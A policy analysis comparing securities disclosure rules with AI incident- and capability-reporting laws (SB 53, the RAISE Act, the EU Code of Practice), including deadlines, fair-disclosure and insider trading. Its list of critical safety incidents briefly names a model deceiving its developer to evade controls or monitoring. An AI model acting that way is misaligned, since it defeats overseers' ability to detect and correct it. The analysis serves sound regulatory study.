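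Their trigger is well chosen, since a developer can observe a capability months before it has a product to release. But the trigger depends on the developer's own plan, so a developer that defined its risk levels vaguely, or set them very high, would seldom observe anything it had to announce. Lawmakers would need to add at least a few capabilities that count as major for every developer.

### The clocks in AI law

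The AI laws described earlier do set deadlines, some of them shorter than Form 8-K's. California's and New York's apply to what both statutes call a critical safety incident, which takes one of four forms:

- Somebody steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result.
- The developer loses control of a model, with the same result.
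- A catastrophic risk, as the statute defines it, materializes and causes harm.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

The requirement of death or injury in the first two was added in the final round of amendments to the California bill, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. Under this requirement, a developer whose model weights were stolen would have no incident to report under that heading until somebody was hurt or killed, when the warning would be of little use.

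The deadlines below come from the text of the California statute in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025); the New York State Senate's amending bill, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026); and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025).

| Rule | What starts the clock | Time allowed | Who gets the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Discovery of a critical safety incident | 15 days | Cal OES |
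| RAISE Act | A determination that a critical safety incident has occurred, or facts that support a reasonable belief that it has | 72 hours | The new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Discovery that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | A suitable authority, such as the police |
| EU Code | Awareness of the model's involvement in a serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | The AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |
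| EU Code | The same for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights | 5 days | The same |
| EU Code | The same for a death | 10 days | The same |
| EU Code | The same for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days | The same |

California allows 15 days to report an incident and New York allows three, although both define the incident in the same words. The more important difference is what starts the clock. A developer in California might argue that it had not "discovered" an incident while its staff were still looking into one. In New York, the 72 hours begin once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, even if nobody at the company has drawn that conclusion. That is stricter than Item 1.05, where the clock starts when the company makes its own decision, subject only to a ban on unreasonable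 delay.

The European Code also covers incidents in which a developer suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model was a cause. Its deadlines vary with the harm. A developer gets five days to report a stolen model but ten to report a death, probably because speed matters more where the damage can still spread. After the first report, the developer must send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The initial report can therefore be incomplete, as under Item 1.05. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists these follow-up requirements among the benchmarks for judging how companies report.

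All these reporting deadlines start with an incident. In its findings, the California legislature gave a broader purpose for timely incident reports, which is to let the government respond "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public. But a capability can emerge without an incident. If a developer learned from a test that its model could guide a novice through making a nerve agent, and nobody had yet tried, none of the first three kinds of critical safety incident would have occurred. The remaining kind, deception by the model, is the only one that can occur before anyone is harmed, but it covers a model deceiving its developer, not a model's ability to help a criminal.

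Both states also learn about capabilities from the release reports and internal-use summaries described earlier, but the reports are due when a model is released and the summaries are due on a schedule. Neither state has a deadline that starts when a dangerous ability is discovered.

The EU comes closer by requiring a company to notify the European Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition for systemic risk, or after the company learns that it will, according to the Commission's page on the AI Act, *Article 52*. The condition is formally about "high-impact capabilities," but in practice most companies will look at the Act's computing threshold. They can know before training ends that a model will cross it, according to the Act's preamble in the copy published by Mishcon de Reya. The Commission can therefore learn that a powerful model is coming, but not what it will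 be able to do.

The Code of Practice is the only one of these laws and codes with a trigger tied directly to changes in what a model can do. A company that signs the Code must update its report on a model if it has good reason to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. The listed reasons include a material change in capabilities through further training, new tools or more computing power at the time of use. If the company makes the change deliberately, it must finish the update before releasing the changed version. If it discovers an ability the model already had, it must finish the update within "a reasonable amount of time" and then give the AI Office access to it within five business days.

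That leaves a large gap before release, because the company doesn't have to write the first report until it puts the model on the market. The Code partly fills this gap by requiring a company to estimate, in its safety framework, when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of its models has reached, and to give its reasons. An official who reads that a company expects to reach the next level in the autumn can plan for it, even if the estimate is wrong.

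### GPT-6 Astra, from suspicion to release

When a report is due depends heavily on which event triggers it, as the case of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached Critical cyber capability, the highest level in its safety policy. It placed Astra at that level on September 1 and began releasing it on September 3, starting with selected organizations.

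The table below shows when each deadline would have run out if it had applied to a capability of this kind. None did, and OpenAI, as a private company, did not file 8-Ks. The middle column is based on a hypothetical internal finding by OpenAI's staff on August 21, a date chosen only for illustration.

| Clock | Suspicion, August 7 | Internal finding, August 21 (hypothetical) | Designation, September 1 |
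|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours (imminent danger) | August 8 | August 22 | September 2 |
| 72 hours (RAISE Act) | August 10 | August 24 | September 4 |
| 5 days (EU Code, cyber breach) | August 12 | August 26 | September 6 |
| 4 business days (Form 8-K) | August 13 | August 27 | September 8 |
| 15 days (SB 53) | August 22 | September 5 | September 16 |

Every deadline counted from August 7 would have passed before the release, even California's 15 days. If counted from the designation, only the 24-hour deadline would have. Form 8-K's four business days would have ended on September 8 because of Labor Day, five days after customers began to receive the model. If the deadlines were counted from an internal finding, the result would depend on a date that only the company knows. California's 15 days would have ended before the release only if OpenAI had made its finding by August 18.

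Starting the deadline earlier therefore helps more than shortening it. With the longest deadline in the table, the warning comes by August 22 if the deadline runs from suspicion. With the shortest, it comes on September 2 if the deadline runs from designation. A developer also controls the designation date, because it can hold the meeting whenever it likes, and it is free to schedule the release for two days later.

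To its credit, OpenAI announced its suspicion before any law required it to, so the public had 27 days' notice instead of two. This case therefore can't show how a more secretive developer would behave. OpenAI's staff may also have had their suspicions for some time before the announcement on August 7, and a regulator who wanted to count from the day the suspicion arose would need the test records to identify it.

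A trigger based on suspicion would also produce more false alarms than one based on a designation. A developer that "cannot rule out" a danger, as Anthropic in effect said of Claude Opus 4 and biological weapons in May 2025, may simply have weak tests. The SEC's staff wanted companies to report immaterial incidents under a different item so that a filing under Item 1.05 would indicate a material one. An AI regulator could likewise keep unconfirmed reports separate from confirmed ones, and let a developer withdraw a report that further tests had disproved.

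### The Medicare breach and the limits of discovery

A reporting deadline that is counted from discovery doesn't start until the company learns of the problem. A portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, was breached in June 2026. OpenAI knew about it in August and reported it to the Australian government on September 10.

Without exact dates for the first two steps, the delays can only be given as ranges. OpenAI learned of the breach after 32 to 91 days and told the government 10 to 40 days later. Had California's 15-day deadline applied, a report on September 10 would have met it if OpenAI learned of the breach on August 26 or later. New York's 72-hour deadline would have passed by September 3 at the latest, and the European five-day deadline for a cyber breach by September 5.

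A strict deadline could have brought the report forward by a week or more, perhaps by over a month, but it could not have shortened the delay before August. Even if OpenAI had called the Australian government within an hour of learning about the breach, the government would have heard at least a month after it happened. Those earlier weeks mattered more to the people responsible for the portal, because an agency that knows about an intrusion can close the hole, check what the intruder saw and warn the people affected.

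Starting the reporting period at the breach itself would be unfair, since a company can't report what it doesn't know. Form 8-K can count from the event for a bankruptcy or a contract because the company takes part in it. A better remedy is to require companies to look for incidents. The EU's Code asks companies to check police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and to make it easy for users and other companies to tell them about problems. A developer whose software agents work on the internet can also check the logs of what those agents did. If the logs contain clear evidence of a break-in, a law could reasonably start the reporting period after a short time for reviewing them, whether or not anyone has looked.

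Under New York's somewhat narrower wording, the 72 hours start when the developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief, so unread facts in a log may not count. The word "learning" also leaves open whose knowledge matters. If an engineer noticed something strange and told the legal department two weeks later, the company would have a reason to argue that it knew nothing until the lawyers did, unless the law says otherwise.

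### Whether a clock that waits for a finding rewards not testing

If the duty to report begins with a finding, a developer can avoid it by not testing for dangerous abilities. This weakness is worse for AI capabilities than for cyberattacks. Victims of a cyberattack often find out without looking, because their files stop opening or a ransom note arrives, while a dangerous ability in a new model may go unnoticed until somebody tests for it.

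A developer's temptation to skip a test depends on what happens after the result is reported. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a biology test will give an alarming result, and that such a result would delay the release by six weeks. Running the test then adds an expected delay of 0.3 × 6, or 1.8 weeks, while skipping it adds none. If the result led only to a confidential letter to an official with no power to act on it, the developer would have much less reason to avoid the test.

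Developers have other reasons to test, and these remain when reporting becomes compulsory. They want to know what they are selling, so they will measure a model's ability to find software flaws, which is valuable to companies that defend networks. Staff who worry about the risks will press for tests, and so may customers. A developer that skipped an obvious test before a disaster would also struggle to defend itself in court. But hardly anyone pays for a model because it can help with a pathogen, so the commercial reason to test is weakest for one of the dangers that matter most. Neither California nor New York sets a deadline for reporting a capability finding, so there is little experience of how developers would respond to such a deadline.

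A looser trigger would not solve the problem by itself, because a developer that doesn't look at the evidence can avoid forming a suspicion almost as easily as it can avoid making a finding. New York's reasonable-belief standard is harder to evade because it can apply to a company that has seen the evidence and refuses to draw the conclusion, but it still requires some evidence.

The dependable solution is to make the tests compulsory at points the developer can't avoid. The Code of Practice partly does this. Companies must run lighter tests throughout a model's life at trigger points defined in advance, which can be based on time, the amount of computing used, the stage of development or the number of people with access. They must also carry out a full risk assessment before the model goes on the market. In the example above, a developer that couldn't release its model without a biology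 test would gain nothing by skipping it. However, each company chooses its own trigger points for the lighter tests, which weakens the requirement. According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission can enforce the Act's rules on these models from August 2, 2026, for example by demanding information or access, so it has had little time to find out whether companies choose sensibly.

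A law could also treat a missing test as an event. For example, a developer might have to test a model for a short list of dangers each time it doubled the computing used in training, and again before its staff used the model widely. If it had no result within ten days of one of those points, it would have to tell the regulator and explain why. It would have to report an alarming result within 72 hours, marked as unconfirmed. The developer could still run the test badly, but it could no longer avoid reporting by skipping the test.

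## Fair disclosure and selective leaks

A reporting deadline sets when a company must tell the public or a regulator about an event, but other people usually know earlier. Bankers and lawyers learn of a merger before shareholders do, and outside testers learn what an AI model can do before most of its users. Securities lawyers use the term "selective disclosure" for a company giving important non-public information to some people before others. The SEC's Regulation FD, short for "fair disclosure," has restricted the practice in the United States since October 2000.

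### What Regulation FD covers

Before the rule, many companies told stock analysts or large investors about their earnings before telling everyone else, and those who heard first could trade before the price moved. The SEC's *Selective Disclosure and Insider Trading* (2000), the release that adopted the rule, also describes how analysts had a reason to write favorably about the companies they covered, because managers could hand out information as a favor and companies sometimes shut critical analysts out of calls and meetings. The SEC received nearly 6,000 comment letters on its proposal, most of them from individual investors who wanted the rule.

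Regulation FD applies when a company gives material non-public information about itself to certain listeners. The official text, in eCFR's *General rule regarding selective disclosure*, lists four groups:

- brokers and dealers, and people associated with them;
- investment advisers and large institutional managers, and people associated with them;
- investment funds, including hedge funds, and their affiliates;
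- holders of the company's securities, if the company could reasonably foresee that they would trade on the information.

The rule covers only disclosures by the company's senior officials, including its investor-relations and public-relations officers, and by any other employee or agent who regularly talks to market professionals or shareholders. An executive can't avoid the rule by telling a junior colleague to disclose the information. But an employee who leaks a secret in breach of a duty to the company is not acting on its behalf, so the leak does not put the company in violation.

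If the speaker knows, or is reckless in not knowing, that the information is material and non-public, the company must publish it simultaneously. If the disclosure was accidental, the company must publish promptly. Deloitte's *Regulation FD* (2000), which reproduces the whole regulation, defines this as within 24 hours or by the start of the next day's trading on the New York Stock Exchange, whichever is later, at the latest. The time runs from when a senior official learns of the slip and knows, or is reckless in not knowing, that the information was material and non-public. If the official learns of it at 3 p.m. on a Tuesday, the company has until 3 p.m. on Wednesday. If the official learns of it on Friday evening, the company has until trading opens on Monday. It can publish on Form 8-K or by any other method that reaches the public broadly.

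A company may still share secrets with people who owe it a duty of trust, such as its lawyers and bankers, and with anyone who expressly agrees to keep them confidential. The rule also exempts most communications in connection with a registered public offering.

The SEC's original proposal for Regulation FD covered disclosures to anyone outside the company. Commenters objected that this would interfere with ordinary dealings with customers, suppliers and regulators, so the SEC limited the rule to disclosures to people likely to trade or to advise others on trading. A company can therefore brief a government department or give a reporter an exclusive without triggering the rule.

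Regulation FD also does not create a duty to disclose. It governs only whom a company may tell first, so a company that tells nobody about a discovery complies with the rule, however important the discovery is.

### Three cases at the edge

The rule uses the same test of materiality as the rest of securities law. A company may therefore give an analyst an immaterial detail even if that detail completes a "mosaic" of facts that is material as a whole, but it may not break a material fact into pieces that seem immaterial and disclose them one at a time.

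The SEC tested the limits of the fair disclosure rule in *SEC v. Siebel Systems*. In 2003 the software company's finance chief told investors at private events that its sales prospects were improving. The SEC argued that he was more optimistic in private than the company was in public. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2005. He found that the private remarks added nothing material to what Siebel had already published, and said that executives do not have to repeat their public statements word for word. He also criticized the SEC for parsing individual words and verb tenses.

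Netflix raised the separate question of where a company has to publish. In July 2012 its chief executive, Reed Hastings, wrote on his personal Facebook page that members had watched more than a billion hours of video in June. The share price was already rising that day, and it went from $70.45 to $81.72 by the end of the next trading day. More than 200,000 people followed the page, but Netflix had never told investors to look for company news there. The SEC took no action against Netflix or Hastings. In a 2013 report, it explained that companies may use social media if they first tell investors which accounts to watch. Staff at AI developers often announce test results on their own accounts, so a listed developer needs to tell investors about those accounts beforehand.

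The AT&T case came closest to the conduct the SEC had in mind in 2000. In early 2016 AT&T expected to miss analysts' revenue forecasts because it was selling fewer smartphones. According to the SEC, three investor-relations executives called analysts at about 20 firms and gave them internal figures, and the analysts cut their forecasts to a level AT&T could beat. In December 2022 AT&T agreed to pay $6.25 million and each executive agreed to pay $25,000, without admitting wrongdoing.

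Under the SEC's *General Rule Regarding Selective Disclosure*, a set of staff answers, a company may privately confirm a forecast it has already published, but it must consider whether the confirmation adds material information. If it does, the confirmation can break the rule. The answer depends partly on how much time has passed since the forecast. If a developer announced in January that it expected a new model by June, telling a fund manager in late May that the model was still on schedule could give the manager material information.

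### Whether companies spoke publicly or went quiet

Opponents of Regulation FD predicted a "chilling effect" in which executives who could not tell on the spot whether a fact was material would stop talking to outsiders. Supporters replied that investors would not tolerate silence.

Isabel Wang (2007), in *Private Earnings Guidance and Its Implications for Disclosure Regulation*, studied companies that had guided analysts privately before Regulation Fair Disclosure. Some began publishing their guidance, while others stopped giving any. Companies that stood to lose more from competitors learning their plans were more likely to stop.

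The rule seems to have hurt small companies most. Gomes, Gorton and Madureira (2007), in *SEC Regulation Fair Disclosure, Information, and the Cost of Capital*, found that small companies lost about 17 percent of their analysts on average, while large ones gained about 7 percent. Small companies also had to offer investors a higher return, and the effect was stronger where the information was complex. Private conversations had apparently been an easy way to explain a complicated business to the few people willing to listen. The stock market was also falling in those years, so it is harder to know how much of the change the rule caused.

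This evidence is relevant to AI because findings about a model's abilities are complex, and a developer may prefer to explain them to a few specialists rather than to the public. If the law prohibited telling only the specialists, the developer might not disclose the findings at all.

### Trading in somebody else's shares

Unlike Regulation FD, which restricts what companies say, insider trading law restricts how people use what they know. A pending appeal may decide how broadly that law applies.

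Matthew Panuwat was head of business development at Medivation, a drug company that a larger one was about to buy. According to the law firm Proskauer, the SEC alleged that he bought call options on Incyte, another drug company, seven minutes after Medivation's chief executive emailed that the buyer was ready to sign. A call option is a right to buy shares at a fixed price, so it gains value if the shares rise. The trial court reasoned that news about one company was material to the other because both belonged to the same niche of the industry. Lawyers use the term "shadow trading" for trading one company's securities on inside information about another.

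In April 2024 a jury found Panuwat liable. The judge ordered him to pay $321,197.40. That was three times his profit, according to the law firm Freshfields, so he had made about $107,000. The SEC relied on the misappropriation theory, under which a person breaks the law by trading on information in breach of a duty to whoever entrusted him with it. The SEC did not have to prove that Panuwat knew Medivation had forbidden the trades, according to Patterson Belknap's *Shadow Trading Conviction Draws Maximum Penalty*.

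Panuwat appealed, and three judges of the Ninth Circuit heard the case on June 11, 2026. Much of the argument was about Medivation's trading policy, which barred employees from using the company's secrets to trade in "another publicly traded company" and then listed competitors, partners and a few other kinds of company. One judge called the SEC's reading of that policy a "stretch." Another suggested that the SEC would still win if there was any evidence that the companies were competitors. Akin's *Both Sides Receive Skepticism from Ninth Circuit in SEC v. Panuwat* (2026), published on June 17 while the ruling was pending, predicted that Panuwat would get a new trial at best. If the court upholds the verdict, it will be the first federal appeals court to accept the shadow-trading theory, according to The Regulatory Review's *Ninth Circuit to Consider “Shadow” Theory of Insider Trading*.

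The theory matters for AI because news about one developer's model often moves other companies' shares. On January 27, 2025, a week after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model called R1, the chipmaker Nvidia's shares fell about 17 percent, erasing nearly $600 billion in market value. An engineer at an American developer who expected an unreleased model to cause a similar fall could bet against Nvidia without owning any shares in their employer. Whether that is illegal may depend on how the employer worded its trading policy, which is a weak basis for protecting the public.

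Regulation FD leaves a related gap, because it covers only information about the company making the disclosure. Anthropic was worth more than $2 trillion when its shares began trading. If it privately told a hedge fund about a new ability that would add $1 billion to its own value, the 0.05 percent change would probably be too small to matter to its shareholders. The same ability might destroy half the value of a $3 billion software company. The fund could then make a large profit by trading on a disclosure that Regulation FD did not cover.

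### Bets on unreleased models

Prediction markets let people profit from a secret without buying shares. They sell contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens. If a contract that pays $1 costs 20 cents, somebody who knows the event will happen can turn $10,000 into $50,000.

OpenAI fired an employee for using its confidential information in connection with prediction markets, according to a Wired report that Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* summarizes. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes Wired as calling this the first confirmed case of a large technology company firing someone over prediction-market trades. Unusual Whales, a financial data analysis company, flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts that had bet on OpenAI events, including the release dates of GPT-5 and the video generator Sora.

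That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because many people follow rumors about OpenAI closely, and a group of new accounts making the same correct bet may have read the same rumor. These bets also concerned release dates, not dangerous abilities. Still, someone with inside information can reveal it by trading as well as by telling others. If the price of a contract on a developer announcing its most dangerous class of model suddenly tripled, a foreign intelligence service could infer that an announcement was likely.

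Prosecutors have begun to treat such trades as crimes. On May 27, 2026, they charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer, with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. He allegedly made about $1.2 million on Polymarket, a large prediction market, according to Sidley's *Prediction Market "Insider Trading" Revisited* (2026). He had bet on which celebrities would top Google's annual search rankings, allegedly after looking at the company's internal data. The Justice Department (2026) stresses that the charges are allegations. They concern search data rather than an AI model, but the same reasoning would apply to an engineer who used internal information to bet on a model's release.

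A court accepted part of that reasoning in October. Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a US Army master sergeant, allegedly made more than $400,000 by betting on the American operation to capture Venezuela's president, which he had helped to plan. The judge refused to dismiss the charges. She held that the federal law on commodities trading covers people who misuse confidential information entrusted to them, according to Legal 500's *Court Allows First Prediction Market Insider Trading Prosecution To Proceed* (2026). She left the question of whether his bets were "swaps," a type of contract the law regulates, for trial. Van Dyke pleaded not guilty, and his trial was due to start on December 7, according to The Straits Times' *Soldier claims military bets on secrets is common, US says*.

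Two of the charges against him rest on provisions written for government secrets. One provision bars federal employees and agents from trading on non-public information they get through their jobs, so it could apply to an official who tests AI models for the government and bets on the results, if the law covers those bets as contracts.

### Who hears about a model first

At least five groups can learn of a capability before the public does. Regulation FD treats these groups very differently, and it applies only if the developer is a reporting company.

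| Who hears early | How they find out | Whether Regulation FD limits what a listed developer tells them |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | They test the model before release | Not normally |
| Government institutes | They test the model or receive confidential reports | No |
| Selected customers | They get access to a restricted model | Only if they are also market professionals or shareholders likely to trade |
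| Investors | They meet executives or join a funding round | Yes, unless they agree to confidentiality |
| Employees | They build and use the model | No, but insider-trading law and company policy apply |

Selective access has become more important as developers hold back models with strong hacking abilities. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to chosen organizations. The public version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI plans to loosen restrictions for approved users through a program called Daybreak. Selective access is meant to let defenders find and fix flaws before attackers can use similar models. But a security company with access can sell better protection than a rival without it, so the developer's choice of customers affects who wins business.

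Evaluators are in much the same position as the analysts of the 1990s. They need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model, and a developer that dislikes their findings can choose somebody else next time. In 2000 the SEC exempted credit-rating agencies from Regulation FD if they used the information they received only to produce ratings and published those ratings. The exemption is no longer in the rule, but the same reasoning could also apply to AI evaluators, who have a better claim to early access if the public eventually sees their conclusions.

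Regulation FD began to apply to Anthropic when it became a reporting company in November 2026. In October, prediction markets marked the company down by about 4 percent on news of its third-quarter revenue, as Mowshowitz noted, and Regulation FD did not yet restrict who could hear the figure first. Now Anthropic's executives may not privately tell a fund manager that an unreleased model will open a large new market, unless the manager agrees to keep it confidential. If an executive reveals it accidentally, Anthropic must publish it by the rule's deadline for such disclosures.

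Anthropic's business partners are a harder case, because some are also shareholders. Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the buyers in a $26 billion private share sale alongside the listing, according to *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026). Nvidia may need to know about a coming model to plan its chip production. Anthropic can tell Nvidia without publishing the information if it has no reason to expect Nvidia to trade on it, or if Nvidia signs a confidentiality agreement. A bank with a brokerage business raises a similar problem when it receives a restricted model to protect its network, because the rule also covers disclosures to brokers. Anthropic needs an express confidentiality agreement with the bank before sharing anything material.

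Regulation FD doesn't cover most other conversations about Anthropic's models. Under the rule, the company can brief one government and not another, give one evaluator access and refuse the next, or withhold a dangerous test result from everyone. While OpenAI is private, it may describe its unreleased models to favored investors without publishing anything, though the ban on fraud still applies.

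### A draft rule for capabilities

The AI laws described earlier have no counterpart to Regulation FD. They specify which reports go to officials and which to the public, but not whom else a developer may tell first. A fair-disclosure rule for capabilities would need to borrow the structure of Regulation FD and change the list of listeners:

1. The rule covers any non-public finding about a model's abilities that a reasonable regulator would consider important for preventing serious harm.
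2. It applies to every frontier developer, listed or private, when senior staff or people who regularly deal with outsiders share such a finding.
3. The developer tells the regulator before it tells anyone else outside the company, apart from its own advisers and the evaluators who helped produce the finding.
4. It may then tell a class of recipients, such as companies that maintain essential software. It must publish the criteria for joining the class and offer the same information to every qualified member at the same time.
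5. Recipients agree to keep the information confidential and not to trade on it in any company's securities or in any prediction market.
6. After an accidental disclosure, the developer informs the regulator within 24 hours, and the regulator decides who else needs to know.
7. The developer publishes a general description of the finding by a fixed date, which the regulator can postpone for written reasons.

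The trading ban in the fifth element would close the gap that the hedge fund exploited in the earlier example, however the Ninth Circuit rules. The second element is needed because a private developer's secrets are just as dangerous as a listed company's.

The main objection is that equal access is the wrong goal for dangerous information. An investor who hears bad news late loses money, and publishing the news to everyone at once fixes the unfairness. But if a developer announced to everyone at once that its model could break into a common type of hospital server, criminals would find out at the same time as hospitals. If hospitals need 60 days to repair the flaw and attackers could find it 30 days after hearing about it, a public announcement on the first day leaves the hospitals exposed for a month. If the developer instead tells the hospitals privately and waits 60 days to announce it,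 they can repair the flaw before attackers hear about it.

This is a decisive objection to immediate publication, but Regulation FD never required that in every case. It lets a company share a secret with anyone who promises to keep it, and forbids the company to favor people who are likely to profit from it. The draft rule makes the same distinction, so the hospitals get their head start, but the developer can't limit it to the hospitals that buy its products. Security researchers already do something similar when they report a flaw privately to the software's maker and publish it later, often after 90 days.

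The most serious difficulty with equal treatment within a class is the size of the class. If each recipient independently has a 1 percent chance of leaking the secret, the chance of at least one leak among *n* recipients is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 33 percent for 40 recipients and 98 percent for 400. A rule that included every hospital in the country would probably expose the secret. The developer should therefore first tell the few companies that can repair the software, and let hospitals receive the repair without a full explanation of the danger. This still treats all hospitals equally, though it favors software makers over them.

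"All governments" would also be a poor class, because no American developer would send the same warning to Britain and North Korea, and no American president would allow it. A narrower class might include governments that have agreed to protect the information and share their own findings in return. Even these governments could use a newly discovered flaw to spy on other countries instead of repairing it. The developer could reduce that risk by telling the software's maker no later than it tells any foreign government.

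Membership criteria can hide favoritism too. A developer could require each defender to have 500 security engineers, which would exclude small water companies and most rural hospitals while appearing neutral. The regulator should approve the criteria in advance and hear complaints from organizations that the developer turns away. It should also forbid developers from excluding a qualified evaluator because of what that evaluator published about an earlier model.

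Developers might still respond as some companies did to Regulation FD, by giving up private warnings, because warning a whole class takes contracts, background checks and a regulator's approval, far more work than phoning one trusted security company. Developers should therefore have to inform the regulator even when they plan to tell nobody else, and the regulator should be able to order them to warn a class that needs it. In an emergency, a developer should be free to call whoever can stop the harm first, but should have to warn the rest of the class within a day.

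## What a company may withhold because it would help competitors

American securities law has no general exemption for material facts that would help competitors. A company must disclose such a fact if a form or the ban on misleading statements requires it, though it has a few narrow ways to withhold details. It can often stay silent when no rule requires disclosure.

### The secret at Timmins

In November 1963 Texas Gulf Sulphur, the mining company whose case later supplied the balancing test in *Basic*, drilled a 655-foot hole near Timmins, Ontario. Over about 600 feet, the rock averaged roughly 1.2 percent copper, 8.3 percent zinc and nearly four ounces of silver per ton. One of the company's geophysicists and four of its expert witnesses later said they had never heard of a comparable first hole.

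Texas Gulf did not yet own all the land it wanted around the hole, so its president told the exploration team to keep the result secret, even from other directors. The team hid the hole and deliberately drilled another in barren rock. The company bought land until late March 1964, then resumed drilling, and on April 16 it announced a discovery of at least 25 million tons of ore. Its shares had closed at about $17 on the day drilling first began and sold for about $58 a month after the announcement.

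In *SEC v. Texas Gulf Sulphur Co* (1968), the federal appeals court in New York accepted the company's silence about its ore discovery. The court said in a footnote that the timing of disclosure was a matter for managers' business judgment, as long as they followed the reporting rules of the SEC and the exchanges. Keeping the discovery quiet had served a valuable corporate purpose. It benefited the company and the shareholders who stayed, but landowners, and shareholders who sold during the months of silence, would presumably have asked for more money if they had known.

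Some of the people who knew about the hole also bought shares. Before the discovery, they and the people they allegedly tipped owned 1,135 shares. By the end of March, they owned 8,235 shares and options to buy 12,300 more. The court held that anyone with material inside information must either disclose it or stay out of the market. The insiders could not disclose the discovery because the company needed to keep it secret, so they were not allowed to trade either.

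The court also treated the purchases as evidence that the discovery was material, since some of the insiders had never bought such options before. Similarly, if an AI developer called a test result unimportant but tightened security around the model that same week, the tighter security could be evidence that the developer thought the result was important.

By April 11, rumors of a big copper strike had reached the New York newspapers. Texas Gulf replied the next day that the reports were exaggerated and that drilling had produced only "preliminary indications that more drilling would be required." According to the SEC's experts, the company had already found at least 6.2 million tons of ore. The company's experts answered that nobody could have calculated a figure so early.

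The appeals court could not tell whether the statement would have misled a reasonable investor, so it returned the question to the trial judge, who had cleared the company. He changed his mind in *Securities and Exchange Com'n v. Texas Gulf Sulphur Co* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 1970). Twenty shareholders testified that they had sold because of the statement, while twelve had held on or bought more. The judge ruled that a company that chooses to answer rumors must give a true picture, including the basic facts it knows.

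Texas Gulf could lawfully keep its drilling results secret for months, but its insiders could not trade on them and the company could not deny them. Leonard Moore, one of the dissenting appeals judges, worried about the effect on research departments. A company could be accused of concealing a promising result if it kept quiet, or of misleading people if it announced the result and nothing came of it. The Second Circuit majority answered that Texas Gulf should have published its drilling results as of April 10 and let investors judge them. An AI developer answering a rumor about an unreleased model could similarly give the test score, date and conditions without adding its opinion.

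A company has a weaker case for keeping quiet about a model's dangerous abilities than about an ore discovery. If Texas Gulf had had to announce its discovery at once, it would have had less reason to pay for exploration. Similarly, a developer that had to publish a new training method would lose much of the reward for inventing it. Keeping quiet about a model's ability to help make a nerve agent protects no such reward, though it may help the developer avoid scrutiny.

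### Contracts with passages missing

When a form asks for information, the company must provide it. It must file its important contracts as exhibits, and these often contain prices and technical details that interest competitors much more than investors. According to the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's *Optimizing the U.S. Public Company Disclosure Framework* (2026), most of the more than 100 items in Regulation S-K apply whether or not the information is material. So a company needs permission to leave out even details that investors don't care about.

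The older way to get permission to withhold information is confidential treatment, under Rule 406 for registered offerings and Rule 24b-2 for continuing reports. The company files a public version with the omissions marked and sends the SEC the full text with an application. The SEC's *Confidential Treatment Applications Submitted Pursuant to Rules 406 and 24b-2* (2019) requires the company to identify an exemption in the Freedom of Information Act, the federal law that lets people request government records, and explain why investors don't need the missing text. The company must also justify how long it wants the text withheld and consent to the SEC sharing it with other agencies and Congress.

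SEC staff decide whether to grant a company's request to withhold text, and they can ask the company to restore some of it. They do not allow the company to omit material information, even if it has kept that information secret. To extend the protection, the company must apply before the order granting it expires. Under Rule 24b-2, *Nondisclosure of information filed with the Commission and with any exchange*, the SEC can also reconsider the order at any time, for example when somebody requests the document, and revoke it.

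Most companies now skip this procedure for contracts. Since April 2019, Item 601(b)(10)(iv) of Regulation S-K has let them redact exhibits themselves. The company puts a notice on the first page, marks each redaction with brackets, and sends the SEC the full text only if the staff ask for it, as the law firm Skadden (2024) explains. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn, Robert Jackson, then an SEC commissioner, dissented from the change, objecting to companies redacting information without first filing a request. In its release, quoted by Skadden (2020), the SEC maintained that it had not changed what companies could redact.

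The SEC's *New Rules and Procedures for Exhibits Containing Immaterial, Competitively Harmful Information* (2019) let a company redact information only if it was immaterial and publishing it would cause competitive harm. In June 2019 the Supreme Court ruled in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* that commercial information could be "confidential" under the Freedom of Information Act without proof of substantial competitive harm. The SEC followed in November 2020 by replacing its competitive-harm requirement. A company may now redact immaterial information if it customarily and actually treats that information as private.

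Suppose an AI developer agrees to buy $20 billion of computing power over five years. It could probably redact the hourly price of each chip, because investors can see the total. The 2019 test required it to believe that competitors could use the price against it, but now it only has to show that it always keeps such prices private. Neither test would let it hide a clause allowing the supplier to cancel the whole contract if the developer's revenue fell, because that would matter to investors.

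The current rule is cheaper for everyone, which may be reason enough to keep it for chip prices. But redactions that companies make themselves have no expiry date, and a company whose confidential-treatment order is more than three years old can replace the order with such a redaction. The SEC expects many, if not most, companies to do so. Information that once needed new approval every few years to stay secret can then be withheld indefinitely unless SEC staff question it.

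### Targets and totals

Some disclosure rules contain their own exceptions for competitive harm. A listed company must explain how it pays its top executives, but it can withhold a performance target if publishing the target would cause competitive harm. The company decides this itself, using the standard for confidential treatment, though the SEC's staff can challenge the decision. If the company withholds the target, it must say how difficult the target will be to reach.

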